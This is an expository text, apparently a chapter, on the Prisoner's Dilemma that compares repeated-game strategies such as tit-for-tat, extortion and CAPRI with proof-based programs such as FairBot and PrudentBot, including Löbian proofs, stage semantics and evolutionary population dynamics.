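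These strategies look only at the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome: p(CC), p(CD), p(DC) and p(DD), with the player's own move first. From them we can read off how much the player's probability of cooperating changes compared with its last move:

p(CC) − 1, p(CD) − 1, p(DC), p(DD).

Over a long game, a player can't keep switching from cooperation to defection without also switching back. So these four changes, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, average to zero. Now suppose the player chooses the probabilities so that in every outcome the change equals α times its own payoff, plus β times the opponent's payoff, plus a constant γ. Then the same combination of the *average* payoffs must also be zero:

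απ₁ + βπ₂ + γ = 0,

where π₁ is the player's average payoff and π₂ the opponent's.

For tit-for-tat, the four changes are 0, −1, 1 and 0, each a quarter of the difference between its own payoff and the opponent's in that outcome. So α = 1/4, β = −1/4 and γ = 0, and the equation gives π₁ = π₂. The four-point bound also implies this, because a lead of at most four points, averaged over all rounds, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Ueda (2021) shows more generally, in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a zero-determinant strategy*, that tit-for-tat enforces equal average payoffs in exactly the games where it is unbeatable.

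Other strategies in the family enforce unequal payoffs. For example, a player can enforce π₁ = 2π₂ by cooperating with probability 0.8 after (C,C), 0.3 after (C,D), 0.5 after (D,C) and 0 after (D,D). Against an opponent who always cooperates, the player averages about 2.29 and the opponent about 1.14. Press and Dyson call such strategies extortionate. If the opponent changes its play to raise its own payoff, the extortioner's payoff rises by twice as much. The opponent does best by always cooperating.

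When the extortioner plays tit-for-tat, the extortioner enforces π₁ = 2π₂ and tit-for-tat enforces π₁ = π₂, so both average payoffs must be 0. Two extortioners also average 0 each. Like DefectBot, an extortioner is safe from defectors in the long run but can't cooperate with another extortioner.

### Partners and rivals

Game theorists now sort many of these strategies into *partners* and *rivals*. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) defines the two terms by long-run average payoffs. A partner gets R against its own copy, and any opponent who pushes it below R also gets less than R. A rival never gets less than its opponent. Generous tit-for-tat is not a rival, but it is a partner if q is below the limit given earlier. Constant defection and extortionate strategies are rivals but not partners.

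Without mistakes, tit-for-tat gets the full cooperative payoff against its own copy and never does worse than its opponent. Murase and Baek call a strategy with both properties a *friendly rival*. This result requires averaging payoffs over an endless game. If future payoffs are discounted, no strategy can have both properties. It would have to cooperate in the first round to get the full payoff with its own copy, and a constant defector can then take a lead that it never gives back.

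FairBot meets both definitions in a single game, since it cooperates with its copy and never earns less than its opponent. Unlike tit-for-tat, it doesn't have to cooperate first and find out afterwards whether that was a mistake.

Mistakes make friendly rivalry difficult in repeated play. A friendly rival has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones, but the two look the same. Murase and Baek searched for strategies that restore cooperation after rare mistakes and never fall behind an opponent in the long run. None of the 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round qualify, but 8 of the 65,536 that remember two rounds do, as do about 7 trillion of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ that remember three.

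They single out CAPRI from the last group because its rules are easy to state: cooperate after mutual cooperation, accept punishment for your own mistake, punish the other player's defection once, recover cooperation if somebody cooperates during mutual defection, and otherwise defect. Suppose two CAPRI players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round, the other player defects as punishment while the one who made the mistake cooperates. Both then return to cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players would not, because the one who made the mistake would retaliate against the punishment.

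A constant defector doesn't accept the punishment. If it starts defecting after a period of cooperation, CAPRI loses one point in that round and then, barring further mistakes, defects for as long as the defector does. Three rounds of memory are enough to distinguish an opponent that accepts punishment from one that doesn't. With only two rounds, an opponent could repeatedly exploit the rules that let CAPRI recover from mistakes.

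### Tit-for-tat and FairBot compared

The table assumes the usual payoffs, a sound proof system for FairBot and, except in the last row, no mistakes.

| | Tit-for-tat | FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The same opponent's previous move | The opponent's source code, and a proof about what it will do |
| Loss to a constant defector | 1 point in the first round, then none; the defector finishes 4 points ahead | None |
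| Dependence on the future | Exploiting it doesn't pay if δ is at least 1/3; a known last round invites defection | None; it works in a single round |
| Effect of errors | One wrong move starts alternating defections, and the average payoff between two copies falls from 2 towards 1 | A wrong move affects only that game; a faulty proof checker can remove the guarantee |

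## How FairBot's reasoning resembles a repeated game

In a one-shot game, a program has no earlier rounds to respond to. But if two programs run each other's code, each run can contain another, and these nested runs can take the place of earlier rounds. FairBot searches for proofs instead of running its opponent, but its matches can also be worked out step by step, and at each step it follows a strategy known from repeated games.

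### Nested simulations as earlier rounds

The obvious way to bring tit-for-tat into a one-shot game is to run the opponent and copy its action, but two such programs would run each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a little randomness. The result is ε-grounded Fair Bot, which appeared earlier as one of the programs that can be in equilibrium with FairBot:

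```
ε-GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(ε-GroundedFairBot)
```

Suppose two copies play each other with ε = 0.1. The first copy has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it runs the second copy, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise runs the first again. Eventually one of these runs cooperates immediately. The run that started it copies that move, as does each earlier run, back to the original program. So both players cooperate with probability 1.

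The chance of exactly n nested runs is (1 − ε)ⁿε, which is also the chance of exactly n further rounds in a repeated game that continues with probability δ = 1 − ε after each round. The innermost run corresponds to round 1, in which tit-for-tat cooperates without any evidence. Each run around it corresponds to the next round, in which tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move. The outermost run, whose output determines the payoffs, corresponds to the last round.

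### The same losses and the same thresholds

Against DefectBot, ε-grounded Fair Bot averages −ε and DefectBot averages 3ε. In the repeated game, tit-for-tat loses 1 point against a constant defector, which gains 3. Dividing these totals by the game's average length, 1/ε rounds, gives the same averages. Likewise, tit-for-tat falls at most 4 points behind its opponent, so ε-grounded Fair Bot falls at most 4ε behind on average.

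The condition under which defecting doesn't pay also carries over. Let q be the probability that an opponent cooperates with ε-grounded Fair Bot. The opponent can't tell whether it is being simulated, so it cooperates with probability q in the simulation as well. ε-grounded Fair Bot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent then averages

3[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

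If ε is below 2/3, this increases with q, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If ε is above 2/3, the opponent does best by always defecting. Since δ = 1 − ε, the 2/3 limit on ε is equivalent to the 1/3 minimum for δ against tit-for-tat.

With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), the repeated game's two thresholds, 1/2 and 2/3, also reappear. An opponent that always defects earns 5ε + (1 − ε), which is at most the 3 points for mutual cooperation if 1 − ε is at least 1/2. An opponent that defects only occasionally gains 2 points from each defection, but a defection in the simulation loses it 3 points with probability 1 − ε, so 1 − ε has to be at least 2/3 to deter it.

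A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot but makes matches between two copies longer. With ε = 0.001, the loss averages a thousandth of a point and a match between two copies averages 999 nested runs. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan called this a little wasteful, since the time FairBot needs to prove its copy's cooperation doesn't depend on an ε. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the number of runs at random without carrying them out.

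Oesterheld's method works for any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last action. Grim trigger doesn't qualify because it depends on the whole history. A strategy that repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected doesn't qualify either, because it also depends on its own last move.

Like tit-for-tat, ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it 3 points instead of 2. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be sensible if a strategic player wrote the opponent. Such a player might randomise over programs, submitting CooperateBot with probability ε, TitForTatBot with probability (1 − ε)ε, and so on up a list in which each program tests its opponent against the one before. Defecting against CooperateBot gains 1 point if the player submitted CooperateBot, but loses 3 if the player submitted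 TitForTatBot, so it raises the average score only if ε is above 2/3. At ε = 2/3, the probabilities match those in the extreme equilibrium mixture that Duclaux and colleagues found, which puts 2/3 on CooperateBot and 2/9 on TitForTatBot, with FairBot(k) in place of the rest of the list.

### More than two players

In a three-player game, each program has two opponents to run. If it runs both with probability 1 − ε, new runs can start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, such a program finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1, this upper bound is 1/9.

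In some games with several players, a program can deter defection by running only one opponent. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs one of the other players at random and copies its action. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the other two defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). On average, the defector gains q points from its own defections and loses 2q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε) points from theirs, so it gains nothing overall if ε is at most 1/3.

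This works because a defection punishes everyone. In another game, player 1 has to punish a particular player by taking 3 points from player 2 and giving them to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 runs player 2's program and sees a defection, player 2 might only be responding to a defection by player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them defected first.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers, counts how many come before the first one below ε, and simulates that many earlier rounds. To simulate the previous round, it runs every program, including itself, on the same sequence with the first number removed. To go back two rounds, it removes two numbers. All programs in a simulated round therefore compute the same round number, and they all stop at round 1. The number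 of runs still multiplies, but most are duplicates, so the programs can store each result and reuse it.

If all players share one random sequence, these programs can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its threat point. They can also use the whole history, which makes grim trigger possible.

Without a shared random sequence, programs that only simulate each other can't reach some equilibria. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. Tennenholtz's programs, which compare source code, can sustain this outcome, but simulating programs can't, because a pirate's program can limit its defections to times when its random numbers put it in a late round. The other programs detect the defection only if their numbers put them in an even later round, which happens too rarely to deter it.

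### Simulation against proof

Oesterheld's 2022 note uses Löb's theorem to show that FairBot and ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperate with each other. Let E be the sentence "ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with FairBot". PA proves each line:

1. If PA proves E, FairBot cooperates. This is FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then E is true, because ε-grounded Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's cooperation.
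3. □E → E, from lines 1 and 2.
4. E, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of E and cooperates, and ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates with probability 1.

CIMCIC looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against ε-grounded Fair Bot, it doesn't need Löb's theorem, because that statement follows directly from ε-grounded Fair Bot's code.

PrudentBot is harder to satisfy because it requires its opponent to defect against DefectBot, and ε-grounded Fair Bot does so only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore uses a version of PrudentBot that accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ = 1, PrudentBot defects, and ε-grounded Fair Bot still cooperates with probability ε.

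### Evaluating FairBot's matches in stages

For modal agents such as FairBot, we can work out a match in stages numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, using one rule:

*□φ is true at stage n exactly when φ is true at every stage before n.*

At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so every box is true, even □(0 = 1). At each stage, each program's code then determines its action. Once □φ becomes false, it stays false, so each box can change only once. A modal agent's code contains finitely many boxes, so the actions eventually stop changing. These final actions are the ones the programs actually take.

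Logicians call this method Kripke semantics. Barasz and colleagues note that it lets a computer work out the outcome of any match between modal agents, and two of them wrote a program that checked the paper's results.

The early stages describe situations that PA can't rule out. At stage 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At stage 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't, and at stage 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't. PA proves a statement about a match if the statement holds at every stage, PA+1 proves it if it holds from stage 1 on, and PA+2 proves it if it holds from stage 2 on. If PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, so no early stage describes what happens in the actual match.

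FairBot's rule is now to cooperate at stage n if the opponent cooperated at every earlier stage. This is grim trigger, played over stages instead of rounds. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* also reads "provably cooperates" as "had always previously cooperated", and concludes that FairBot resembles an unforgiving bot rather than tit-for-tat, which would look only at the previous stage.

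The table shows four of FairBot's matches, with FairBot's action first. CupodBot here has an unlimited search, and WaitFairBot(0) cooperates if PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates.

| Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | (C,D) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| FairBot | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| CupodBot | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,C) |
| WaitFairBot(0) | (C,D) | (D,C) | (D,D) |

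In the first row, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 because no defection has happened yet, and defects from stage 1 on. A grim trigger player in a repeated game would have lost one point in the first round. FairBot loses nothing, because only the settled outcome, (D,D), determines its payoff. ε-grounded Fair Bot loses a little on average, because its payoff comes from a random round, which is round 1 with probability ε.

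The row also shows why PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot but PA can't. FairBot defects from stage 1 on, but not at stage 0.

When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem becomes an induction over the stages. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every stage. Then φ is true at stage 0, because every statement of the form □ψ is true there. That makes □φ true at stage 1, so φ is true at stage 1, and so on. Both FairBots cooperate at stage 0, and they cooperate at every later stage because neither has defected before it.

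An opponent can delay its first defection. If it cooperates at stages 0 to 99 and defects from stage 100 on, FairBot still cooperates at stage 100 but defects at every later stage. Whatever the opponent does, (C,D) occurs at one stage at most, so a match can't settle on it. But that stage can come arbitrarily late, which means none of the systems PA+1, PA+2 and so on can prove that FairBot is safe against every opponent.

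WaitFairBot(0) defects at stage 0, so FairBot defects against it at every later stage. A FairBot that uses PA+1 ignores stage 0, so it keeps cooperating, and WaitFairBot(0) cooperates from stage 1 on.

Another comment on the same post uses days instead of stages to explain why two players who follow Payor's rule cooperate. Suppose player 1 defects today. Under the rule, player 2 must have betrayed player 1 yesterday, by defecting even though player 1 had cooperated two days ago. But player 2 would have defected yesterday only if player 1 had betrayed it two days ago, by defecting. Player 1 can't have both cooperated and defected two days ago, so it doesn't defect today.

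### Is FairBot the only program of its kind?

FairBot, Slepnev's rule and Payor's rule look different but are equivalent, so the post *is there only one fairbot* asks whether every unexploitable modal agent of rank 0 that cooperates with its own copy is equivalent to FairBot. A modal agent has *rank 0* if its decision depends only on how the opponent treats it, not on how the opponent treats other programs.

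Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy. Unlike FairBot, it defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a rank-0 agent can't defect against CooperateBot if Peano Arithmetic proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. In that case FairBot cooperates with the agent at every stage, as CooperateBot does, so the agent has to treat them alike.

According to a reply to the post, FairBot is the only such agent if the code contains no box inside another box, but not otherwise. We can check the first half with the stages. Without nested boxes, a rank-0 agent can distinguish only four situations: it is at stage 0, or the opponent has so far always cooperated, always defected, or done some of each. An agent that cooperates after unbroken defection loses to DefectBot. One that cooperates after a mixed record loses to an opponent that cooperates at stage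 0 and defects forever after. So an unexploitable agent has to defect in both of these situations, which leaves four possible agents:

| Agent | At stage 0 | After unbroken cooperation | Settled outcome with its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | D | D | (D,D) |
| Cooperates only if PA is inconsistent | C | D | (D,D) |
| WaitFairBot(0) | D | C | (D,D) |
| FairBot | C | C | (C,C) |

Only FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. WaitFairBot(0) would cooperate after unbroken cooperation, but two copies of it both start by defecting, so they never meet that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists as "suspicious" a similar version of tit-for-tat that defects in the first round.

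The reply's counterexample with nested boxes is the program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates, written □□[the opponent cooperates]. At stage n, this condition depends only on the stages up to n − 2, so the program is a grim trigger that reacts one stage late. It cooperates with its own copy at every stage. If an opponent settles on defection, the program does too, so it cannot be exploited.

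FairBot and the □□ program settle on the same action against DefectBot, but they get there at different stages. FairBot defects from stage 1 and the □□ program from stage 2. PrudentBot's test of how its opponent treats DefectBot uses PA+1, which ignores only stage 0. So FairBot passes the test, and PrudentBot cooperates with it at every stage. The □□ program still cooperates with DefectBot at stage 1 and fails:

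| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| □□ program | C | C | C | C | D |

FairBot therefore gets 2 against PrudentBot and the □□ program gets 0, so the two programs aren't equivalent. A PrudentBot that used PA+2 for the test would ignore stage 1 as well and cooperate with both.

The reply gives further counterexamples. Programs with three or more boxes in a row react even later to a defection. A FairBot that uses PA+1 ignores what the opponent does at stage 0. It gets 0 against PrudentBot, as the □□ program does, but it gets 2 against WaitFairBot(0), where both FairBot and the □□ program get 0.

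## Whether defectors can spread among conditional cooperators

A program that does well in a single match can still die out in a population. Suppose many programs meet in random pairs, and a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average and rarer when it earns less. Game theorists call this process *replicator dynamics*. A program's earnings then depend on the mix of programs in the population, which changes over time.

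In a population of FairBots, each program gets a payoff of 2. A newly arrived DefectBot gets 0, so it can't spread. Defectors can spread only after some other program has become common.

### Entering a population of defectors

Conversely, a few FairBots can spread among DefectBots. If a share x of the population are FairBots, each FairBot averages 2x, because it gets 2 from other FairBots and 0 from DefectBots. DefectBots average 0 whatever x is, so FairBots gain ground at any positive share, even one in a million.

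FairBot spreads slowly at first because rare FairBots seldom meet. Under replicator dynamics, FairBot's share of the population, x, grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x), so FairBots starting from a small share x need roughly 1/(2x) units of time to become common. In one unit, the share of a program that earns one point more than average multiplies by about 2.7. Starting from 1%, FairBots need about 50 units, and from one in a million, about 500,000. A lone FairBot has nobody to cooperate with and gets 0 like everyone else, so in a finite population its success depends on luck until there is a second one.

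Tit-for-tat has a harder start because it loses a point to each constant defector. Over a whole match, it gets 2/(1 − δ) from another tit-for-tat player and −1 from a defector. A defector gets 3 from tit-for-tat and 0 from other defectors. If x is now the share of tit-for-tat players, they earn more than the defectors when

2x/(1 − δ) − (1 − x) > 3x, which simplifies to x > (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| δ | Share tit-for-tat must exceed |
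|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.5% |

Below this share, tit-for-tat dies out unless chance raises it above the threshold. The threshold approaches zero as matches get longer. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* uses long-run average payoffs, in which the first-round loss doesn't count. A single tit-for-tat player among 99 constant defectors then takes over the population with probability 1.3%, slightly more than the 1% it would have if neither strategy had an advantage.

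### How CooperateBots let defectors in

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, just as it does with another FairBot. When only these two programs are present, every match ends in mutual cooperation and each program gets 2, so selection favours neither. Their shares change only by chance, as some programs happen to leave more copies than others. Biologists call this *neutral drift*.

The CooperateBots do no harm until a DefectBot arrives. Let f be the share of FairBots in the mixture, and suppose that a few DefectBots enter. The other programs still average about 2. A DefectBot gets 0 from each FairBot and 3 from each CooperateBot, which averages 3(1 − f). This is no more than 2 if f is at least 1/3. For other payoffs, the condition is

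f ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), FairBots have to make up at least half of the mixture.

Suppose drift has left a population with 20% FairBots and 78% CooperateBots, and the other 2% are DefectBots. DefectBots average 2.34 points, FairBots 1.96 and CooperateBots 1.94. DefectBots multiply, but this reduces the share of CooperateBots they can exploit. Once there are fewer than two CooperateBots for every FairBot, FairBots earn more than DefectBots again, and the DefectBots eventually disappear.

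This recovery requires some FairBots to survive, but in a finite population they may already have died out by chance. In that case, DefectBots replace all the CooperateBots, and everyone gets 0 until new FairBots appear and start to spread.

A few defectors help prevent CooperateBots from spreading by drift. If DefectBots make up a share d of the population, FairBot averages d points more than CooperateBot, because only CooperateBot loses a point each time it meets a DefectBot. So selection works against CooperateBots as long as mutation keeps producing DefectBots. CooperateBots are most likely to spread by drift after a long period without defectors.

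CliqueBots don't have this problem. A CooperateBot that arrives among CliqueBots gets −1 from each of them and soon dies out. But a CliqueBot that differs only in a comment gets 0 from the others and dies out too. FairBot doesn't require identical code, so it cooperates with more programs, including CooperateBot.

### The same cycle with tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator just as it does with its own copy. A constant defector gets 3/(1 − δ) from an unconditional cooperator but only 3 from tit-for-tat, while the players already present get 2/(1 − δ) from each other. Tit-for-tat must therefore make up at least 1/(3δ) of the mixture to keep defectors out. This threshold is 37% at δ = 0.9 and approaches FairBot's 1/3 as δ approaches 1.

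In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied constant defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in finite populations with mutation. The population cycles through these strategies in that order, even though constant defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium.

If players sometimes make mistakes, unconditional cooperators don't need luck to replace tit-for-tat. As we saw earlier, rare mistakes reduce the average payoff between two tit-for-tat players to about 1 per round. An unconditional cooperator still gets nearly 2 from tit-for-tat, because it never retaliates and so cooperation quickly resumes. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives this as the reason unconditional cooperators easily invade a tit-for-tat population. A mistake between two FairBots affects only that game, so it gives CooperateBot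 no such advantage.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if rare newcomers can't spread in a population that uses it. *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed that no deterministic strategy, including tit-for-tat, is evolutionarily stable.

Adding two kinds of newcomer at δ = 0.9 shows how tit-for-tat fails. One is tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates with tit-for-tat in every round and so gets the same 20 points as everyone else. The other is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round. Tit-for-tat retaliates, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the match, which gives tit-for-tat about 8.9 points. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against a single defection, so both players cooperate from then on and it gets 17 points. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats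 earns more than tit-for-tat and spreads. An opponent who defects every other round can then exploit tit-for-two-tats.

This result assumes that players never make mistakes. According to *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, when there is always some chance of a mistake, a deterministic strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence occur sometimes, so a newcomer that would respond differently to any of them can't remain neutral. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because after an accidental defection a patient player does better to forgive than to retaliate.

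### PrudentBot

FairBot's trouble starts with CooperateBots, so one remedy is a program that defects against them. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot for this purpose:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA has a proof that X(PrudentBot) = C
       and PA+1 has a proof that X(DefectBot) = D:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PrudentBot's first test is the same as FairBot's, so it is unexploitable for the same reason. The second test is whether the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. As we saw, no rank-0 agent can both defect against CooperateBot and provably cooperate with FairBot.

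PA can't prove that either FairBot or PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which the second test requires. A PrudentBot that used PA for both tests would therefore defect against FairBots and its own copies.

PA+1 is strong enough for both proofs. The earlier proof for FairBot also works for PrudentBot because PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates.

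PA can verify that these PA+1 proofs exist, so it proves that FairBot passes the second test. Only the first test remains, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and vice versa. Two FairBots with different code are in the same situation, and Löb's theorem again leads to cooperation. The same argument works for two PrudentBots.

Using PA+1 for both tests would bring the problem back. Showing that such a program defects against DefectBot requires knowing that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. The second test must therefore use a stronger system than the first. That system can be much stronger, which lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without becoming less safe. Duclaux and colleagues point out that programs with limited searches have no stronger system available and can only allow longer proofs.

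In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots and a few PrudentBots, a PrudentBot that meets a CooperateBot earns one point more than a FairBot would, and the CooperateBot earns three points less than it would against a FairBot. CooperateBots no longer spread by drift, because selection now works against them.

In a population of CooperateBots, DefectBots, FairBots and PrudentBots, a DefectBot also never earns more than a PrudentBot, whatever the share of each program. Both earn the same from a CooperateBot, but a PrudentBot earns 2 from a FairBot or another PrudentBot, while a DefectBot earns 0 from either.

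### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. They expect the objection that it is a virtue to cooperate with someone who trusts you blindly. They answer that we are too quick to think of programs as people, and that in real life we defect without hesitation against many things that behave like CooperateBot.

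Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus also has a "choice", because it could mutate and make the person so ill that they have to go to hospital, where it might cause an outbreak. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus nearly always "cooperates", but nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return.

The example works because the virus's behaviour doesn't depend on what the person will do, and because the person doesn't care what happens to the virus. Barasz and colleagues accept that the person might negotiate with a virus that could predict their behaviour, and that the payoffs would no longer be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma if the person cared as much about the virus as about their friends.

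A CooperateBot submitted by a strategic player is a harder case. The program doesn't respond to its opponent, but the player might submit TitForTatBot at other times, as in Oesterheld's argument for cooperating.

TitForTatBot runs PrudentBot against CooperateBot and defects because PrudentBot defects there. PrudentBot therefore gets 0 against TitForTatBot, while FairBot gets 2. Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains one point against each CooperateBot and loses two against each TitForTatBot. If these are the only opponents that treat FairBot and PrudentBot differently, PrudentBot does better only when there are more than two CooperateBots for every TitForTatBot. So even someone with no qualms about exploiting CooperateBot may do better with FairBot, depending on the mix of opponents.

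### When complicated programs cost more

PrudentBots may not last either. Once they have driven out the CooperateBots, every match between PrudentBots and FairBots ends in mutual cooperation, and both programs get 2. The population can then drift from PrudentBots to FairBots, just as it drifted from FairBots to CooperateBots. When few or no PrudentBots are left, CooperateBots can spread again.

If complicated programs cost more to run, selection itself pushes in this direction. Suppose that a program pays a small cost c for each level of nested boxes in its code. CooperateBot and DefectBot pay nothing, and FairBot pays c. PrudentBot pays 2c, because its second test assumes that PA is consistent, which puts one box inside another. The best reply to each program is now as follows:

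| Opponent | Best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | FairBot | 2 − c |
| FairBot | CooperateBot | 2 |
| CooperateBot | DefectBot | 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 0 |

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, because either player could save c by submitting CooperateBot instead. Only DefectBot is a best reply to itself, and no two different programs are best replies to each other. If players must pick one of these four programs without randomizing, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, however small c is.

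But players can also choose at random, and this changes the result. Suppose both submit CooperateBot with probability c, PrudentBot with probability c/3, and FairBot otherwise. With c = 0.03, that is 3% CooperateBot, 1% PrudentBot and 96% FairBot. Each of the three then averages 1.97:

- CooperateBot pays no cost and gets 2 from 99% of its opponents, but −1 from PrudentBot.
- FairBot gets 2 from everyone and pays 0.03.
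- PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 2 from the rest, for an average of 2.03, and pays 0.06.

DefectBot averages only 0.09, so the players are in equilibrium. Each gets 2 − c, the same as two FairBots would get after subtracting their costs. CooperateBots avoid the cost of guarding against defectors, and PrudentBots make up for their higher cost by exploiting CooperateBots.

PrudentBot gets the highest possible payoff from each of the three programs, so no other modal agent does better against this mixture. A rival would have to match it with only one level of boxes, which means getting FairBot to cooperate and still defecting against CooperateBot.

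The stages from the previous section show that this is impossible. FairBot cooperates in the end only if the rival cooperates with it at every stage. At stage 0, FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with everyone, so at stage 1 the rival can't tell them apart and has to cooperate with CooperateBot too. CooperateBot never changes its behaviour, so a rival without nested boxes keeps cooperating with it at every later stage.

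A population doesn't settle at this equilibrium, because small departures from it slowly grow. CooperateBots gain on FairBots when PrudentBots are rarer than c/3, and PrudentBots gain on FairBots when CooperateBots are more common than c, so their numbers rise and fall like those of prey and predators. In informal simulations with slightly different payoffs, nearly every starting mixture of the four programs ended up in a large cycle. FairBots made up almost the whole population most of the time. Occasionally CooperateBots became common, PrudentBots multiplied by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed very rare.

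### Simulations with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues simulated a larger population with the payoffs used here and no complexity costs. Each program can read its opponent's full code (they also ran versions in which it can't). The eight programs are:

- CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot(k) and CupodBot(k), with the same large k for the last two.
- TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. It has no memory, so the results say nothing about tit-for-tat in repeated play.
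- DBot, which does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot, which defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's treatment of it.

The equilibria of this game fall into the three groups described earlier, with full, partial and no cooperation. In the partial cooperation group, each player submits CooperateBot half the time, OBot a third of the time and EBot a sixth of the time, and both cooperate in 11 out of 18 matches. In the no cooperation group, players submit either DefectBot every time or a mix of DefectBot and OBot, with OBot making up at most a third.

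The fully cooperative equilibria contain only FairBot(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Without TitForTatBot, FairBot(k) needs a share of at least 1/3, as in the mixture with CooperateBot above. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot, so including it can lower FairBot(k)'s minimum share to the 1/9 derived earlier.

To find out which equilibria a population reaches, Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting mixtures at random and followed each under replicator dynamics. All 1,000 ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The programs that survived varied:

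| Programs left at the end | Runs |
|---|---|
| FairBot(k), CooperateBot and TitForTatBot | 955 |
| FairBot(k) and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| FairBot(k) only | 8 |
| FairBot(k) and CooperateBot | 7 |

FairBot(k) survived in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%. But these simulations leave out neutral drift. Replicator dynamics describes an infinitely large population, in which the starting mixture fully determines the outcome. The surviving programs all get 2 from each other, so their shares stop changing. In a finite population, the shares would keep drifting, and the CooperateBots' share could eventually exceed two-thirds, the level above which DefectBots can invade. PrudentBot, which would keep the CooperateBots' share low, isn't among the eight programs.

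The results also depend on which programs take part, so Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other sets. Without CupodBot(k), all 1,000 populations again reached full cooperation. Adding DupocTrollBot, which defects only against FairBot(k), and a similar program that defects only against CupodBot(k) reduced that share to 97.5%.

DupocTrollBot gives DefectBot 3 points and FairBot(k) 0, so FairBot(k) can become extremely rare before DupocTrollBot dies out. FairBot(k) is then left with only DefectBots and OBots, and earns points only when it meets another copy of itself. In 23 runs, the population was still at full defection after a billion units of time. These populations may still recover, since FairBot(k) gains on DefectBot whenever its share is above zero. But at a share of one in ten billion, the wait is about five billion units by the formula given earlier.

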